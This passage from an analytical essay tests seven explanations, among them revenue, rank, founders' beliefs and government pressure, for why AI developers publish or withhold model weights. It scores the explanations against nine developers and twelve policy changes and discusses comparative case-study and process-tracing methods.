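| Explanation | What it predicts if chips become scarcer |
|---|---|
| Chip shortage | More openness, because developers can serve even fewer customers themselves |
| Rank | More openness, as Chinese models fall further behind |
| Revenue | Stricter licences at Moonshot, and private flagships at Alibaba |
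| Distrust abroad | No change |
| Price competition | Less openness, if the shortage lets developers charge more |
| Belief | No change at DeepSeek |
| Official policy | Openness while Beijing wants foreign users, limits if it starts to treat top models as strategic assets |

The new rule may make open weights more valuable to Moonshot, because it limits what Chinese companies can rent but still lets an American host run Kimi on its own chips. Publishing the weights is then the easiest way for Moonshot to reach customers it cannot serve itself, unless Washington also sanctions the company.

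A shortage that slows training would have the opposite effect, because a developer that releases one flagship model a year must earn more from each. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, points out that rising training costs already make closed models more tempting to Chinese companies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a company first runs out of chips for serving customers or chips for training.

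The interval between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, which RedMonk put at 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers, should be an early sign of which influence is stronger. If Moonshot's next flagship is late but its weights follow within two weeks of launch, its trouble serving customers will look like the stronger influence. If the weights take months, the need to earn more from each model will look stronger.

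## How well each explanation predicts the record

Each explanation fits some decisions well, and its supporters can usually adjust it to cover the others. A fairer test is to turn each explanation into a fixed rule, apply it to every case, and count its successes and failures. The rule can use only what outsiders could have known before the developer decided, and that decision may come months before the announcement. Jamison and Yu treat a model's openness as settled well before its release, because training and safety work take a long time. For example, the Pentagon awards of July 2025 cannot explain the decision to release gpt-oss, because Altman had announced an open model that March.

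| Explanation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Revenue | A developer that sells access to its models, or has said it will, withholds and guards them, and one that does not sell access publishes them. |
| Rank | A developer withholds a model that is clearly better than the best open model available, and publishes one that is not. |
| Founders' beliefs | A developer follows its founders' last clear statement about openness or security. |
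| Government pressure | A developer does what its own government last publicly urged on openness or security. |
| Government contracts | A developer that has won a large defence contract withholds and guards its models. |
| Incidents | A developer withholds and guards more in the year after a security incident involving its models or secrets. |
| Perceived danger | A developer withholds and guards a model if its own assessment finds that the model may be dangerous. |

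The rules on contracts, incidents and danger predict only tightening, because none of them implies that a developer without a contract or an incident must publish. The mark is "no prediction" where a rule does not apply or the facts are too unclear to apply it.

### The nine developers in December 2026

For openness, the question is whether the developer has published the weights of its best model.

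| Developer | Revenue | Rank | Beliefs | Pressure | Contracts | Incidents | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (private) | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | fits | fits | fits |
| Google DeepMind (private) | fits | fits | no prediction | contradicts | fits | no prediction | fits |
| Anthropic (private) | fits | fits | fits | no prediction | fits | fits | fits |
| Meta (private) | fits | fits | contradicts | contradicts | no prediction | fits | fits |
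| xAI (private) | fits | no prediction | contradicts | contradicts | fits | no prediction | fits |
| Mistral (open) | contradicts | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| DeepSeek (open) | contradicts | fits | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| Alibaba (private) | fits | fits | no prediction | contradicts | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
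| Moonshot (open) | contradicts | contradicts | no prediction | fits | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| **Fits / contradicts** | **6 / 3** | **7 / 1** | **3 / 2** | **2 / 4** | **4 / 0** | **3 / 0** | **5 / 0** |

Several of these marks are open to dispute:

- **Rank:** Two of the marks depend on what companies say about their own models. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the open model is weaker than Muse Wonder, and Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max rivals the leaders. It is unclear how far xAI's best model is ahead of the free ones.
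- **Beliefs:** Altman wanted OpenAI to be more open, but did not say that it should publish its best model. Zuckerberg's August essay favoured openness, though he later said that Meta would not open everything.
- **Pressure:** Washington encouraged open weights but also restricted the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe's exemption probably does not cover Mistral's largest model. Beijing publicly favoured openness while discussing limits with Alibaba.
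- **Contracts:** The Future of Life Institute lists Mistral among the companies seeking defence partnerships, and reports that Alibaba denies American allegations of military ties. Neither fact is enough to apply the rule.
- **Danger:** Meta's mark comes from its tests of earlier Muse models.

The revenue rule gets six of the nine developers right, but it is less informative than that score suggests. All nine sell access to their models, so the rule predicts a private model every time, and guessing "private" for all nine would give the same score.

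A stricter version of the revenue explanation would depend on whether a developer earns most of its money from selling access to its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can pay for cheap AI out of advertising, so this version predicts that both will publish their best models. It is right about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and wrong about Google, Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot, while Mistral and xAI are hard to classify. This change in wording takes the explanation from six right and three wrong to three right and four wrong.

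Nothing in the record contradicts the rules on contracts, incidents and danger, because they can only predict a private model and they cover only American developers, all of which keep their best models private. A developer's nationality predicts openness better than any of the seven rules. Guessing that American developers keep their best models private and others publish theirs is right for every developer except Alibaba. That pattern is recent, since Meta was publishing its best models until 2025.

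Outsiders can compare standing security postures only by whether each developer has committed in writing to protect its weights. The five American developers have done so, and the other four have published no full safety framework.

| Rule | Fits | Contradicts | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rank | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Founders' beliefs | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Government pressure | 4 | 0 | 5 |
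| Government contracts | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Incidents | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Perceived danger | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Nationality again does best, correctly predicting all nine developers. The danger rule was almost certain to succeed here, because developers that set danger thresholds promise security in the same documents. The pressure rule relies on pledges that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta made to the Biden administration in 2023. The revenue rule fails for four developers, three of which publish their best model weights and so have less to guard.

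Written commitments are also a doubtful measure of security. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring about safety than their companies' conduct justified, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for practice.

### The twelve changes

The contract rule makes no prediction about any of the twelve changes. The four recipients of the July 2025 awards had made or decided on all their changes before then, and the later changes were at Meta, which was not a recipient. The other six rules give these marks:

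| Change | Revenue | Rank | Beliefs | Pressure | Incidents | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2, tighter | contradicts | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | fits |
| GPT-3, tighter | fits | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | fits |
| GPT-4, tighter | fits | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | fits |
| Llama 2, looser | fits | fits | no prediction | contradicts | contradicts | no prediction |
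| Grok-1, looser | contradicts | fits | fits | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| Google DeepMind's review, tighter | fits | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| Kimi K2, looser | contradicts | fits | no prediction | fits | no prediction | no prediction |
| gpt-oss, looser | contradicts | fits | fits | no prediction | contradicts | no prediction |
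| Muse Spark, tighter | contradicts | fits | contradicts | contradicts | no prediction | fits |
| Meta's return to open weights, looser | contradicts | fits | fits | fits | contradicts | contradicts |
| **Fits / contradicts** | **4 / 6** | **9 / 0** | **6 / 1** | **2 / 2** | **0 / 3** | **4 / 1** |
| **Security** | | | | | | |
| Anthropic's higher standard, tighter | fits | no prediction | fits | fits | no prediction | fits |
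| OpenAI's limits on staff, tighter | fits | no prediction | no prediction | fits | fits | fits |
| **Fits / contradicts** | **2 / 0** | **0 / 0** | **1 / 0** | **2 / 0** | **1 / 0** | **2 / 0** |

These marks could reasonably be different:

| Mark | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Revenue, Muse Spark: contradicts | Meta announced its first paid access on the same day. If that counts as a prior plan, the rule fits. |
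| Revenue, gpt-oss: contradicts | OpenAI never sold access to this model. But choosing not to sell it was part of the decision the rule has to predict. |
| Rank, GPT-2: fits | OpenAI was ahead but had nothing to sell, so its lead earned no fees. |
| Rank, Llama 2: fits | The model was far behind the paid ones but may have been ahead of the other free ones. |
| Beliefs, gpt-oss: fits | Altman's remark in January 2025 may have reflected a plan OpenAI was already making. |
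| Beliefs, Muse Spark: contradicts | Zuckerberg clearly favoured openness in 2024 but was more guarded in 2025. |
| Pressure, Llama 2: contradicts | The pressure came from two senators, not the whole government. |
| Pressure, Kimi K2: fits | Beijing had favoured openness throughout the two years when Moonshot kept its models private. |
| Pressure, both security changes: fits | The request was about two years old. |
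| Danger, GPT-4: fits | Sutskever said competition was the more important reason. |
| Danger, Meta's return: contradicts | Meta says that extra safety training brought the model within its thresholds. |

Always predicting "tighter" would be right for seven of the changes, because seven were tightenings. Only rank does better, predicting nine correctly. Founders' beliefs also predict seven, revenue and danger six each, pressure four and incidents one.

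The naive rule predicts only five of the ten openness changes correctly, because the other five loosened the developer's posture. It predicts both security changes correctly, but so do revenue, pressure and danger, so these two cases do not show which of these explanations is better. Rank predicts openness best and makes no prediction about security.

### What luck could do

Someone who guessed the direction of all twelve changes by tossing a coin would get nine or more right about 7% of the time. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sets of guesses, and 299 of them have at least nine right (220 have exactly nine, 66 have ten, 12 have eleven and one has all twelve).

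That would be fairly impressive for a single rule chosen in advance. But with seven independent rules, the chance that at least one gets nine or more right by luck is

1 − (1 − 299/4,096)⁷ ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. A rule would need eleven right to bring that chance below 5%. The seven rules are not really independent, since several of them predict tightening in the same cases, so the true figure is probably lower than 41%.

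This calculation also counts the rank rule's three abstentions as errors. All nine predictions the rule made were right, which would happen by coin flip about once in 512 tries. If seven rules each made nine predictions by coin flip, at least one would get all nine right about 1.4% of the time. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation of the rank rule's score.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, part of their 2005 textbook on case studies, warn that facts used to build a theory cannot also test it. Habibi had already used GPT-3 as an example, so by that standard it cannot serve as a test. For Muse Spark, the rank rule's prediction depends on how rank is measured. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index and landed in the top five, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.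 Its gap to the leader favoured publishing it, but its lead over free models favoured keeping it private, and anyone choosing between these measures now already knows which one gives the right answer.

The rank rule's score also depends on the disputed marks for GPT-2 and Llama 2. If those were counted as wrong, the rule would have seven predictions right, the same as always guessing "tighter".

### Cases that are not separate

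The twelve changes came from six companies, and OpenAI and Meta account for eight of them, but the coin calculation treats each change as separate evidence. If each company counted as a single case, a rule would have a one in 64 chance of getting a perfect record by luck, and the chance that at least one of seven rules did so would be about 10%.

Developers also watch one another. DeepSeek's R1 came out shortly before Kimi K2, gpt-oss and OpenAI's limits on its staff, and probably influenced all three. A rule can correctly predict several changes because one company's success led others to copy it.

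Factors also often change together. Meta's rank, products and test results all changed before it kept Muse Spark private in April 2026, and nobody can test what it would have decided if only one of them had changed.

The list of twelve also has the problem that it includes only changes. Decisions to stay the same are just as informative, and some of them count against the rank rule. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored no better than a model anyone could download, but both companies kept them private. Choosing cases by their outcome is a familiar danger in political science. Jason Seawright notes that other scholars have disputed the early criticisms of case studies on this ground, and that the literature on qualitative methods no longer gives the objection sustained attention. It still matters here, because the best rule has no failures among the twelve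 changes, and adding these two decisions would give it two.

### Comparing a few cases

In John Stuart Mill's method of difference (*A System of Logic*, 1843), a researcher compares cases that are alike in almost every way but have different outcomes, and looks for the factor that differs. OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest such pair, but they differ in their customers, their history and their founders' beliefs, so the method leaves at least three possible causes.

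A researcher using the method of agreement compares very different cases with the same outcome and looks for what they share. The method fails when the same outcome has different causes in different cases. For example, Mistral and Moonshot both publish their best models. If Mistral does so mainly because of its founders' beliefs and Moonshot mainly because it lacks chips, the researcher would wrongly reject both causes because the companies share neither.

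Mill doubted that his methods could establish causes outside the physical sciences. Seawright reports that many researchers no longer trust comparisons of this kind, and that George and Bennett argue that practically all of them fall short. One reason is that a factor may make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. A single exception, such as Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro, refutes the strict rank rule that developers with a leading model always keep it private, but not the looser claim that they usually do.

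George and Bennett recommend asking the same general questions about every case and looking for predictions that only one explanation makes. They describe a study that compared five explanations for why allies shared the costs of the 1991 Gulf War. Only one, dependence on the United States for security, predicted that Germany and Japan would contribute so much. The other four predicted smaller contributions, so the result was strong evidence for the security explanation. Among the AI developers, the most useful cases are those where the explanations make conflicting predictions, such as Moonshot's publication of a model that was well ahead of other free ones.

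### Following one decision closely

The alternative to comparing outcomes is process tracing, in which researchers reconstruct how a single decision came about and check each step against the evidence. George and Bennett describe four tests, which they take from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera:

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The explanation survives | The explanation is in serious trouble |
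| Smoking gun | Strong support | Little harm |
| Doubly decisive | Settles the matter in its favour | Settles the matter against it |
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt |

Van Evera's example of doubly decisive evidence is a bank's security camera, which can convict a robber or clear an innocent person. No evidence about the developers is that decisive. The danger explanation passes a hoop test in Anthropic's case, because the company's worrying test results came before it activated its higher standard. Sutskever's 2016 email comes close to a smoking gun for the belief explanation, because OpenAI had nothing to sell when he was already planning for it to share less. The email is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which came seven years later.

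Developers' stated reasons need particularly careful interpretation. George and Bennett cite a study of President Lyndon Johnson's decision to send large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965. Some archival records suggest he weighed every view, but historian Larry Berman concluded that Johnson had already decided and consulted his advisers to build support. George and Bennett therefore suggest asking of any document "who says what to whom for what purpose in what circumstances?"

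In his August essay, Zuckerberg made requests to the authorities, such as a softer line on distillation, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The essay is therefore evidence of what Meta wanted from Washington as well as of what he believed. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Sutskever's admission that competition mattered more than safety, deserve more weight.

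Security decisions leave even less evidence. Dean Rusk, US Secretary of State during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, later said that very little of the planning was on paper. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* uses the example of feeling for change in a pocket. You would almost certainly feel any coins, so finding none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty. Finding no public record of a theft at Anthropic or a new control at Google DeepMind is much weaker evidence that none exists, because either company could easily have kept it private.

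Researchers can partly guard against hindsight by writing down what they expect to find before new evidence appears. Lawsuits have made OpenAI's early emails public, and Meta's internal messages from early 2026 could come out the same way. If revenue was the main reason for closing Muse Spark, the messages should include plans to sell access that predate the decision about the weights. If danger was the main reason, staff should have discussed the biology results before the decision. If the model's rank was the main reason, staff should have compared it with the free alternatives.

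If the messages contradict an explanation, its supporters may revise it. TASO advises that the bigger the revision, the more important it is to test the new version on evidence that wasn't used to develop it.
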